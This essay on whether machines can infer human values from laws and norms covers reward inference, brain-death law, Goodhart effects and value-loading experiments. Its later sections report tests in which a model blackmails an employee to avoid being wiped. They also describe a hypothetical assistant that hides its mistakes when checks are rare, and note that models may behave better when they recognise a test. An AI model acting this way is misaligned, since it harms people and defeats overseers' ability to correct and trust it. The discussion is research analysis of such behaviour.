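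This works like a deposit. Suppose a shop charges £20 extra for every tool it hires out and refunds the money when the tool is returned. The deposit shouldn't affect which tool a customer picks, so someone who sees only the customer's choices can't tell whether there was one. The ambiguity is harmless as long as every customer gets the refund. If the shop let customers keep the tools, it would matter whether they had paid the extra £20. In the same way, a machine that has inferred *r′* instead of *r* may predict people perfectly until something changes what their actions lead to.

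A wrong planner is usually worse. Schwarzer and colleagues summarize several results on this. In 2022 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed that if a machine assumes the wrong model of how people behave, it almost always infers the wrong reward. Many researchers use a model in which people choose better options more often but not always. That model leads to the right actions in the long run only if people take the best action more often than any other. In 2023 Hong and colleagues showed that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to brake, a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward.

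Schwarzer and colleagues avoid choosing a model by training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples with known rewards. They prove that with enough data this does as well as the evidence allows, and it worked on simulated robot tasks even when the demonstrations were poor. But the method requires those known rewards, and people must behave in the same kind of way during training and afterwards.

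Nobody has a collection of this kind for laws. It would have to cover many communities whose values were established without looking at their norms. Private surveys come closest, such as the one that showed what young Saudi men really thought about women working. But if the machine used such surveys, much of its information about values would come from outside the law, as with Dworkin's method.

Communities also change their minds and learn from experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods that allow for human error assume the way people act stays fixed. If a town bans scooters one year and allows them the next, its values may have changed, or it may have learned that scooters are safer than it feared.

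Some of the necessary assumptions are also disputed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments from 1974 in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Someone might likewise say that the lottery player isn't making a mistake, because he is paying for a week of daydreams. Whether that is a good reason to buy a ticket is partly a judgment about values, and the machine would have to get that judgment from somewhere other than his behaviour.

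### What language models infer from ambiguous choices

Language models have learned a lot about people from human writing, so they may already make the right assumptions. The *Deep Value Benchmark*, published in November 2025, tested how nine models interpret choices that fit both a value and a superficial preference.

In one example, a user choosing between AI tools for analysing legal data keeps picking tools that avoid harming people and adapt to the user over tools that correct past errors and always work the same way. The model must then predict whether the user will choose a tool that avoids harm but never adapts or one that corrects errors and adapts. If it picks the first, it has followed the value, and if it picks the second, it has followed the surface feature.

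The researchers built 400 such combinations from six of Ross's duties, five of Schwartz's values and 20 preferences that human raters had mostly judged shallow. Before each question, the model saw 5, 20 or 40 of the user's earlier choices. Across nearly 105,000 answers, the models followed the value 30% of the time, whereas random guessing would give 50%. The best model reached 40% and the worst 23%. Overall, larger versions of a model did slightly worse than smaller ones.

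Seeing 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, as the park calculation predicts, because the value and the surface feature coincided in every choice.

The user's choices fit both explanations equally well, so a model that predicts a taste for adaptable software isn't contradicting the evidence, and the 30% isn't simply an error rate. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value, and that values and surface features rarely coincide perfectly in real life. They also told the human participants in their checks which value or combination of features to look for, so those checks don't show how often people would have followed the value from the choices alone.

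The results of the follow-up tests are harder to explain away. When the researchers told the models to generalize the value, the rate rose only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the surface features. Yet the models did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented. They seem to have had trouble inferring the value behind a series of choices, which is what the norm-based approach requires a machine to do.

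The benchmark tested models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families, which newer systems have long surpassed, and nobody appears to have published a replication. It also tested what models infer from examples in a prompt, not what they learn in training.

Training can go wrong in a similar way. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a research update from June 2026, describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash "appropriate agency". The examples showed the model asking for clarification when a user's question was unclear. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". The examples were consistent with both "ask when the question is unclear" and "always ask".

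It is also hard to tell from a value's description what else a model will learn along with it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on 49 values one at a time and measured how this changed their behaviour on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match. Similarity between the models' internal activity while applying the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45.

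### Two reasons for the same taste in cheese

An experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026) shows one way to resolve this kind of ambiguity. Li, Wichers and colleagues tested whether two models could learn different values from identical examples. The examples were conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they favour affordable things, favour American things, or just prefer the taste.

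Li and colleagues wrote two descriptions of how a model should behave. Both included the same cheese preferences, but one attributed them to affordability and the other to support for America. They trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents discussing the first description, and another copy on documents discussing the second. Then they trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

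The two models generalized differently. The one whose documents had mentioned affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, which the cheese conversations had not covered. The other took more pro-American positions on political, economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the conversations also contributed.

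In terms of the park calculation, the cheese conversations could not change the odds between affordability and America, because both explained the preferences equally well. The documents changed those odds beforehand. People had already written the reason for the preferences in them, so the models didn't have to discover it.

That is encouraging for laws whose makers have explained them. If a council recorded that it banned cars after an accident, a machine can favour safety without waiting for a ruling on scooters. The experiment offers little help with the many norms that have no such explanation. It also gives no reason to think that a model would notice a false explanation. Each model adopted the reason in its own documents, and nothing in the cheese conversations could have shown that the reason was wrong. If a council bans food vans to please restaurant owners but records hygiene as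 the reason, a machine trained this way may conclude that the town cares a great deal about hygiene.

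## Inferred values in situations no norm foresaw

A machine that correctly infers the purposes behind a town's rules from past cases may not succeed with new ones. According to Arbital, finding out facts has a simple core, which includes preferring simple explanations that match the evidence. Minds that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could therefore go on to explain how the planets move. If values have no such core, as Arbital's entry argues, a machine could understand a new situation perfectly and still judge it badly.

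De Font-Reaulx's formula derives a person's attitude to something new from the outcomes that the new thing affects. This works only if the old concepts still describe those outcomes and the person's values are still the right ones to use.

### The definition of death after the ventilator

In 1957 a car crash in Arkansas killed Hugh Smith and left his wife Lucy in a coma. She died 17 days later. A petitioner argued that the two had died at the same moment, since neither had regained consciousness. The Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the claim. It relied on a law dictionary that defined death as a total stoppage of the blood's circulation and the end of functions such as breathing. The court added that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead". The judges thought this so well settled that they refused to consider medical evidence against it.

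*A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (Beecher, Adams and colleagues, 1968), the report of a Harvard Medical School committee, explains why the old definition of death had worked. When someone's heart and breathing stopped, the brain died within minutes, so it didn't matter whether doctors checked the heart and breathing or the brain. With the mechanical ventilator, which breathes for patients who can't, the heart could go on beating after the brain had stopped working. *Controversies in the Determination of Death* (President's Council on Bioethics, 2009) reports that French neurologists had described such patients as "beyond coma" by 1959.

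Suppose a machine had been used to infer the purposes of the definition of death from American law as it stood in 1957. The moment of death determines when relatives inherit, when doctors may stop treatment and when a family may bury the body. These purposes require a definite moment and great care not to treat a living person as dead.

The reasons behind a norm can settle some cases that its definitions didn't foresee. In *Defining Death in Theory and Practice*, Bernat, Culver and Gert imagine a man in an iron lung who has a pacemaker and is still talking. His heart and lungs no longer work unaided, but nobody would want to call him dead. A machine could infer this from the reasons the law protects the living.

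The purposes don't settle what to do about a patient whose heart beats but whose brain has stopped working for good. That depends on what death is, and three accounts agree about nearly every death before the ventilator:

| What death is | Heart stopped an hour ago | Whole brain has failed, ventilator keeps heart beating | Permanently unconscious, breathing unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end of heartbeat and breathing | Dead | Alive | Alive |
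| The end of the organism's functioning as a whole | Dead | Dead, if the organism needs the brain to function as a whole | Alive |
| The permanent loss of consciousness | Dead | Dead | Dead |

The decision about Lucy Smith is only weak evidence against the third account, because the judges treated the dictionary's definition as a fact and did not ask what purpose it served.

Bernat and his colleagues think the ventilator showed that nobody had ever had a precise concept of death, rather than changing the concept. They compare this to a puzzle from the philosopher William James. A hunter walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that it always faces him. He has gone round the squirrel if that means passing to its north, west, south and east, but not if it means passing its front, side and back. People had never needed to choose between the two meanings. James's puzzle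 gives no reason to prefer either, but Bernat and his colleagues argue that the second account of death is closest to what people had always meant, partly because we use the word "death" for dogs too. The philosopher Robert Veatch defended the third account, arguing that consciousness is the essential feature of human beings.

The Harvard committee recommended that doctors declare patients dead once their whole brain had permanently stopped working. It gave two reasons: comatose patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals that needed the beds, and the old definition could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, points out that in the 1960s there was no consistently accepted way to take a living comatose patient off a ventilator. In 1976 a court allowed people to make that decision on a patient's behalf, which relieved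 much of the burden without declaring the patient dead.

Transplants made the question more dangerous. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage in a fall about a day earlier. His family, who had not consented, sued. The surgeons won in 1972 on the grounds that Tucker was already dead because of the state of his brain. A machine reasoning from the old purpose of protecting the living should have accounted for the fact that people who needed organs now had a motive to change when someone counts as dead. The Harvard committee saw this risk and recommended that doctors who declare a death take no part in the transplant.

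### Waiting for the law to catch up

A machine could handle such cases by continuing to learn as people revise their norms. Kansas recognised brain death by statute in 1970. In 1981 a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, defined death as the irreversible end of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Every US state now recognises some version of the brain standard.

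One drawback is delay. Eleven years passed between the French description and the Kansas statute, and doctors had to treat patients in the meantime. The new norm may also lack a clear reason. Clinton argues that the drafters of the 1981 Act deliberately avoided saying how the two standards were related, so that more states would adopt the Act. A machine also could not have worked out the new definition from the old purposes and the facts about ventilators. *A change of heart and a change of mind?*, a historical study of the committee's files, disputes the idea that technology dictated the definition, and finds that medical researchers argued over and negotiated many of its features.

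People still dispute the brain standard. Many accepted it because they thought the body could not function as a whole without the brain. But *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's article, reports that biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis. If that counts as functioning as a whole, some of these patients are alive under the second account in the table. A commission began to revise the Act in 2020 but could not agree and paused the work indefinitely in 2023. New Jersey lets people with a religious objection insist on the heart and lung standard, as *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains.

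The standard based on circulation is now in difficulty too. *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (Stein, 2026) describes a procedure in which doctors declare a donor dead after circulation stops, then minutes later use a pump to restart blood flow to the organs while clamping the vessels to the head. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross told Stein that this takes organs from people who are no longer dead. She is right if circulation itself makes someone alive. If circulation matters only because the brain needs blood, the donor is still dead when it restarts elsewhere in the body. European transplant specialists accept the procedure in *The bucharest international (ESOT) consensus on controlled donation*, as long as doctors reliably keep blood from the brain. American guidelines approved on 6 November 2026 call for surgeons to cut the vessels to the head as well as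 clamp them, after reports of signs of life in donors whose brains had received blood.

### Translating a goal into a new picture of the world

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes the general problem. An agent's goal may refer to things in its ontology, which is its model of what the world contains. If the agent then adopts a better model without those things, its goal no longer has a definite meaning, and this is called an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Once it learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in its model, so it can't tell which states of the room satisfy the goal.

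De Blanc suggests matching each state in the new model to the states in the old one that behave most like it, and carrying their values across. If *s* is a new state and *t* an old one:

U_new(s) = sum over every *t* of P(t | s) × U_old(t)

P(t | s) measures how strongly *s* corresponds to *t*. A program chooses these numbers so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible, including what the agent would see and what its actions would do.

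In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a four-square corridor, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The program matches the ends to the ends and splits the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But if its goal had been the old second square from the left, the new second square would be worth 1 and the new middle square about 0.5.

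The same method might match a ventilated patient without brain function half to the living and half to the dead, and a surgeon couldn't tell from that whether she may remove his heart. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also compares states only by how they behave, whereas the people who argued about death asked what the concept was for. Knowing the purposes of norms therefore gives a machine more to carry over when a concept fails, though such knowledge was enough to settle the case of the man in the iron lung but not Bruce Tucker's.

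### Goodhart's law in a care home

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The best-known version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Similarly, a purpose can become a poor guide once people treat it as a target.

Suppose a care home limits visits in winter to protect its residents from flu. A machine correctly infers that the rule is meant to prevent infections, and the home lets it set the limit. In this invented scoring, each infection subtracts one point, and the first visit of the week means more to a resident than the ninth.

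| Visits per resident each week | Infections in a winter | Value of the visits | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27 | 30 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the staff cut visits from nine to four, infections fell and the residents were better off overall. All the machine's data so far fit the idea that fewer infections are better. Below four visits, infections keep falling but the residents lose more than they gain. If the machine is optimized only to prevent infections, it will ban visits and leave the residents worse off than they were with nine.

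The machine read the rule correctly. The staff stopped at four because they also cared about company, but they didn't need to mention that in a rule about flu. Adding company to the machine's goal, with the right weight, would solve this problem, but the residents may care about other things too, such as deciding for themselves which risks to take. A more capable machine could also think of more extreme measures, such as sealing residents in their rooms. The more options it compares, the more likely it is to have overrated the one it ranks highest.

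The machine can also improve the measure without serving its purpose. If it counts recorded infections, it can lower the count by testing fewer residents. *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the example of a rule that something good has happened whenever people smile. That rule might work well while a machine can do little, but badly once the machine has other ways to make people smile.

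The home could limit what the machine is allowed to do. If it may choose only from four to nine visits, the range the staff have tried, it will choose four, which has the best result in the table. This becomes a problem when a much deadlier virus arrives and the right number is zero for a month, because the machine can't make that change without permission. The limit is itself a norm that people wrote for circumstances they knew.

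Even a limited task can be hard to define. Yudkowsky's example is using advanced nanotechnology to make one strawberry and then stopping, with as few side effects as possible. He wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a simple rule that would let a machine safely identify such a task by observing people. Language models have since become much better at working out what people mean by everyday instructions, but keeping side effects small still requires some account of which effects people mind.

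### A machine that learned its values in 1850

In most American states in 1850, a married woman's wages belonged to her husband. Lawyers explained this by saying that husband and wife were one person in law. A machine that learned from such norms would have inferred that a wife's independence mattered little compared with the unity of the household. If a wife had wanted to publish a book against her husband's wishes, the machine would probably have sided with him. It would also have learned slaveholders' wishes from the Fugitive Slave Act.

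A person with these views could change her mind and would eventually die, but machines with these views might advise courts and draft laws indefinitely, which could make the values much harder to change. We have little reason to think our norms are the first without serious mistakes. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, argue from humanity's moral record that an AI built to follow human preferences might be as likely to cause a catastrophe as to avert one. That is a strong claim, but anyone who would not have trusted the machine of 1850 needs a reason to trust one that reproduces today's values.

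If the machine kept learning as norms changed, it would not be limited to the norms of 1850, but it would follow changes for the worse as readily as changes for the better. Germany stripped Jews of citizenship in 1935, and a machine that kept up with German law would have learned from that too. A machine that helps to draft laws could also mistake its own influence for evidence. If it treats each new law as a sign of what people value, it will count the laws it helped shape as confirmation of its earlier opinions.

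### What people would want on reflection

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a goal called coherent extrapolated volition. A machine with this goal would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wants agreed. The complexity thesis is compatible with indirect goals like this one, as the discussion below Arbital's entry makes clear.

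Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, argued in 1852 that it betrayed the principles of the Declaration of Independence. A machine inferring values from American norms of the time might have concluded that Americans would reject slavery if they thought consistently. But in 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, resolved the same inconsistency the other way, by declaring that the founders had been wrong about equality. Consistency alone doesn't determine which of two conflicting commitments people would give up, so the machine's answer depends on how it models their reflection and whose reflection it counts.

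People would also find it hard to check the result, since it might include values they don't yet hold. If a machine had told slaveholders in 1850 that on reflection they would want abolition, many would have concluded that it was broken. We could reject a correct answer in the same way, or accept a wrong one because we found it flattering. There is also a technical obstacle. In his 2017 article, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had proposed even an outline of a realistic program that could take a full description of the world, including its people, and return their values.

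### Values with a suspicious origin

Another way to revise values is to ask where they came from. Dale and Saad adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments have a similar structure:

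1. Natural selection did much to shape some of our values.
2. Natural selection doesn't track moral truth.
3. We are therefore not justified in holding those values.

Philosophers have used debunking arguments against the desire for retribution and against the low value people place on animals. The norm-based approach could supply more of these arguments, because it involves working out why norms exist. A machine that traced the Fugitive Slave Act to the interests of slaveholders would have had a reason to discount any value it inferred from the Act, even before Congress repealed it.

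It is hard to know where to stop when rejecting values because of their origins. If evolution shaped all our values and none of them tracks moral truth, we have nothing left to correct them with. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible, but narrower ones can extend to values they weren't meant to challenge. A machine might learn to discount our disregard for animals because that disregard grew out of loyalty to our own group, and then discard loyalty to friends and family for the same reason.

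A debunking argument can matter even if it only makes a machine less confident. Suppose a machine advises on prison sentences, and an extra year would serve only retribution. Say the year is worth +2 if retribution matters and −5 if it doesn't, because the prisoner would suffer for nothing. If the machine is 80% confident that retribution matters, the expected value is:

(0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × −5) = +0.6

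If a debunking argument reduces its confidence to 60%, the expected value becomes:

(0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × −5) = −0.8

The machine should now advise against the extra year, although by its estimate retribution still probably matters. If it followed only the moral view it rated most credible, its advice would stay the same. However, the calculation works only if +2 and −5 are on a common scale, and philosophers disagree about how to compare values across moral theories. Dale and Saad favour a moral parliament, in which delegates for rival moral views bargain over what to do and more credible views get more seats.

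### Leaving the decision to people

A machine that is unsure about values can ask people before doing anything that depends on the answer. Asking would let the care home's residents say how much they want visitors and leave room for moral views to change.

Asking people creates problems too. Yudkowsky describes a machine whose goal depends on which of two signals people send. If one goal is easier to achieve, the machine has a reason to make people send the signal for that goal. A learner like Dewey's avoids this as long as it treats the signal as evidence about a goal that stays fixed. People also make mistakes, especially about complicated questions, and may not notice that a policy has gone wrong until it is too late to correct it.

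Asking people to decide can burden them too. Beecher and colleagues thought it wrong to force a family to decide whether to turn off a respirator, and wanted doctors to take the responsibility. Deferring to people also requires choosing whom to ask. In 1850, a machine unsure about the Fugitive Slave Act could have asked the official hearing a case or the person he was about to send back to slavery, but only the official had legal standing to answer.

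## From knowing human values to acting on them

In the last step of the norm-based approach, a machine acts on the values it has inferred from people. The earlier steps all concern what the machine believes. It could get every one of them right, including when and whom to ask, and still use what it had learned for some other purpose.

A language model can recognize a moral objection and still act against it, as an example in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) shows. In a fictional test, a model handles a company's email with the goal of serving American interests. It discovers that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In one sample of its reasoning, the model notes that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail, but decides to do it anyway because a wiped system can't serve American interests.

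### The same knowledge with different motives

Good behaviour in training doesn't show what a system is after. Suppose a travel company trains a booking assistant on ratings. The assistant sometimes books the wrong date, and it can either tell the customer or hide the mistake. Telling the customer earns an average rating of 0.6. Hiding the mistake earns 1 if nobody finds out and 0 if somebody does. If *p* is the chance that somebody finds out, then:

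expected rating from hiding = 1 − p

During training, staff check nearly every booking, so *p* is 0.9 and hiding a mistake earns only 0.1. An assistant that cares about the customer and one that cares only about ratings both admit their mistakes. After the launch, staff check one booking in five, so *p* is 0.2 and hiding a mistake earns 0.8. The assistant that cares about the customer still admits its mistakes, but the other starts hiding them. Both know equally well that customers want to hear about a wrong date, and the one that cares only about ratings uses that knowledge to decide what to hide.

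This is the problem of the lottery player again, except that people are now trying to infer a machine's goals from its behaviour. It helps that they can set up situations in which the two motives lead to different actions, as the test with Kyle does, and examine the machine's internal activity. But they can't test every situation, and a machine that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

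The machine's motives might also be harder to guess than a wish for good ratings. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the worry that training leaves a system with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards. Those drives could lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system or in unfamiliar situations. This worry is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay's author takes the worry seriously but is less concerned than they are.

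Nay argues that companies have legal reasons to want law-abiding machines. Companies might therefore try to load human values into machines, but they may not know how.

### The dispute over what language models have solved

Writers on AI safety used to illustrate the danger with wishes that go wrong. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever its user can describe. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you ask the device to move her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. To exclude every bad outcome, you would have to tell the device how much you care about her health, her peace of mind, the family dog and much else. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless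 it contains an entire human morality.

Present-day language models don't usually misread people like this. If you asked one how to get your mother out of a fire, it wouldn't suggest blowing up the building. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares, more optimistic. His argument runs roughly as follows:

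1. These researchers expected two tasks to be hard. One was to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and the other was to get a machine to care about maximising that function.
2. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones fairly reliably when people asked it.
3. Specifying the function is therefore easier than they expected.
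4. They should therefore think that making AI safe is easier than they used to.

Barnett's argument depends on the difference between understanding human values and making that understanding available. A machine might know exactly what people value and lie about it or say nothing. GPT-4 answers when someone asks, so a designer could in principle use its answers to score outcomes for another machine. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone at MIRI expected advanced machines to be ignorant of them.

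To support his account of the older view, he quotes a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the cartoon where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and the first problem he named was that Mickey's goal left out other things Mickey cared about. Another quotation, from Arbital's entry on identifying values, gives the complexity of value as a central difficulty.

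Yudkowsky thinks this misreads him. In a note added to his essay in 2024, he points out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI and explains that the story is about how much information a wish has to contain. In a later comment, he uses 13,333 bits as a stand-in for that amount, and thinks any figure between a hundred and a billion would raise much the same problem. All those bits have to get into the machine's preferences. He always expected a superintelligent machine to have them among its beliefs, since it would be very good at predicting people. In his view, getting a model to answer questions about the burning building correctly was never the hard part.

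Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, gives a similar reply. To show what MIRI believed at the time, he quotes the abstract of Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*, which warns that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. He has also conceded, in a remark Barnett quotes, that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect machines to handle language this well so early. He treats that as a mistake about the order in which abilities would arrive.

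The two sides therefore disagree about what the original problem was. Barnett thinks it had two parts, and that language models have made much progress on one of them. Yudkowsky and Bensinger think the hard part was always making a machine want the right things, and that the complexity of value mattered because it added to what the machine had to want. Both sides can find support in the same people's writing. Barnett quotes a warning by Soares that extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", which sounds like a worry about specification.

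Barnett thinks it matters little who was right ten years ago. It is more useful to ask whether a readable source of value judgments helps anyone load values into a machine. Sceptics point out that a short program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good. Millions of people can give sensible moral advice, but nobody thinks this solves the problem, because a machine that receives the advice may have no goal of following it.

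The comparison somewhat understates what language models can do. A person on the telephone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a model can read all the relevant documents and judge thousands of cases an hour. Developers can also get the judgments from the system they want to train, so they don't have to build an understanding of values and then connect it to a separate machine. Training can therefore draw on the model's knowledge, though it won't necessarily do so for the right purpose.

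A more technical objection is that good values have to be easier to reach than the alternatives. Suppose that training favours goals with short descriptions, as some researchers think. For a machine that knows little about people, "do what people value" might take 500 bits to describe and "do what raters will approve of" 480. A machine that understands people well already has most of the necessary concepts, so the figures might fall to 50 and 30, but the difference is still 20 bits. If every extra bit halves a goal's chances, the wrong goal remains about a million times as likely as the right one. Nobody has measured such figures for a real system, and the gap could just as well favour human values. But the example shows why understanding values better need not make a machine more likely to adopt them.

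In reply to Yudkowsky, Barnett stressed that language models not only understand what people mean by their instructions but also carry them out as intended. He also asked at what level of ability Yudkowsky expected the trouble to begin. For instance, he asked whether it would count against Yudkowsky's theory if a model as capable as the top 1% of people at long computer tasks generally followed instructions as intended and let people shut it down.

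By 2026, some supporters of Barnett's side were making the stronger claim that developers had partly solved value loading itself. In 2014 nobody knew how to define happiness in a programming language, but developers can now describe the conduct they want in English, train a model on examples of it, and get a model that mostly behaves that way. Even on this account, the problem is tractable but not yet solved. Users can still trick models into misbehaving, and most models have had to behave well only for one conversation or task, which is much easier than keeping the same values for years.

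This seems a fair description of ordinary requests, where a model's conduct is the best available evidence of what it will do next. That conduct is weaker evidence about the situations the email test was designed for, in which acting well would have a bad consequence for the model, such as its replacement.

### Explaining the rules to the model

One way to load values into a model is to teach it the reasons for its rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model. Anthropic mostly prefers good judgment to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does include. It hopes Claude will understand the reasons well enough to construct the rules itself. A few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons that could kill many people, apply no matter what arguments anyone offers.

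Anthropic argues for explaining rules partly because a model may learn more from an unexplained rule than its author intended. For example, developers might train a model to recommend professional help whenever someone brings up an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person. The model might then learn the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than helping the person it is talking to.

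In the constitution, Anthropic gives Claude reasons and hopes that Claude could work out the rules from them, whereas the norm-based approach has the machine start from rules and infer the reasons behind them. Both depend on the machine acting on the reasons once it has them, so experiments on this kind of training are relevant to both.

Li and colleagues attribute some of the differences between Claude's constitution and OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, to a disagreement about whether to give a model clear rules or develop its judgment. They note that people have mostly settled such questions by philosophical argument, and propose testing the answers instead.

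### Examples of good conduct, with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied why Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes chose blackmail in tests like the one with Kyle. They concluded that its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so when it had to act on its own, using tools such as email, it fell back on what it had learned earlier from human writing, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

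The obvious remedy was to show the model good conduct in similar situations. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The model's average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

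They next produced new answers with an added instruction in the prompt, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted temptation in every transcript, but it now discussed the ethics of its choice more often. In one transcript, it could alter performance data that people were using to compare it with a rival system. It objected that the comparison was unfair, but decided to follow proper channels because changing the data would be falsification. Training on the best set of these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

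The best results came from examples even less similar to the tests. In these "difficult advice" dialogues, the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises. The user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or escaping oversight, and the model explains what it thinks they should do. A set of these dialogues with only 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) did as well as the largest set of scenarios modelled on the tests.

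| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests | About 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More good conduct with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Learning to advise others changed the model's own behaviour, which is notable because people often don't follow the advice they give. The advice dialogues also improved its results on a broader automated check of its behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests had barely improved results on broader checks, which suggests that the model had mainly learned how to behave in that kind of scenario.

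These results don't isolate the effect of reasons as cleanly as the table suggests. The model gave its best answers when instructed to admit uncertainty, act openly, keep to established rules and leave final decisions to people. Those answers may therefore have taught these attitudes as well as the reasons for them. A better comparison would keep the attitudes the same and remove only the explanations.

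The way the researchers made the advice dialogues also bears on Barnett's argument. After drafting an answer, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When the researchers skipped this revision, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. So a model's ability to judge conduct against a written standard on request helped produce training examples that changed a model's conduct. This is a practical use for the readable value judgments Barnett described.

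But such judgments can fail. The researchers also tried choosing transcripts with a preference model, a system trained to score answers roughly as human raters would, and this worked even less well than the plain examples of good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model, much like Claude itself at the time, was a poor judge of appropriate behaviour in these unusual scenarios. A judge that is reliable on ordinary conversations can still mislead training in the cases where good values matter most.

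### Whether the model adopts what it learns

Training a model on a document might teach it only to recite the document. Kutasov and colleagues looked for this problem when they trained models on texts about Claude's constitution and on stories that showed AI characters behaving well and explained their reasons. Few if any of the stories were about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. With a large collection of these texts, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

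Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so the training seems to have done more than improve their recall. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained after training on high-quality answers, and even Claude Opus 4.5, a later and more capable model, showed it. Such answers are an imperfect guide to what drives a model's behavior, but they suggest that a model can learn what a character called Claude values without fully taking on that character.

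Later training could also undo what a model has learned. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a small model further reinforcement learning aimed at making them harmless. The versions first trained on the constitution kept their advantage. This is encouraging, but the further training rewarded good conduct, and the researchers don't claim that their methods would protect a model whose later training rewarded cheating.

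They also acknowledge that they can't fully explain why some of the methods work. For example, they wanted the stories to show AI characters with good "mental health", who could set boundaries and stay calm under criticism. They suspect this mattered, but any stories about kind and ethical machines might have worked as well.

### Teaching the reasons before the examples

Li and colleagues tested a method in which a model studies the reasons before the examples. With this method, two models learned different values from the same preferences about cheese. For a more serious test, they wrote a description of how a model should regard its own replacement. The description explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a system with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that its ends justify its means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

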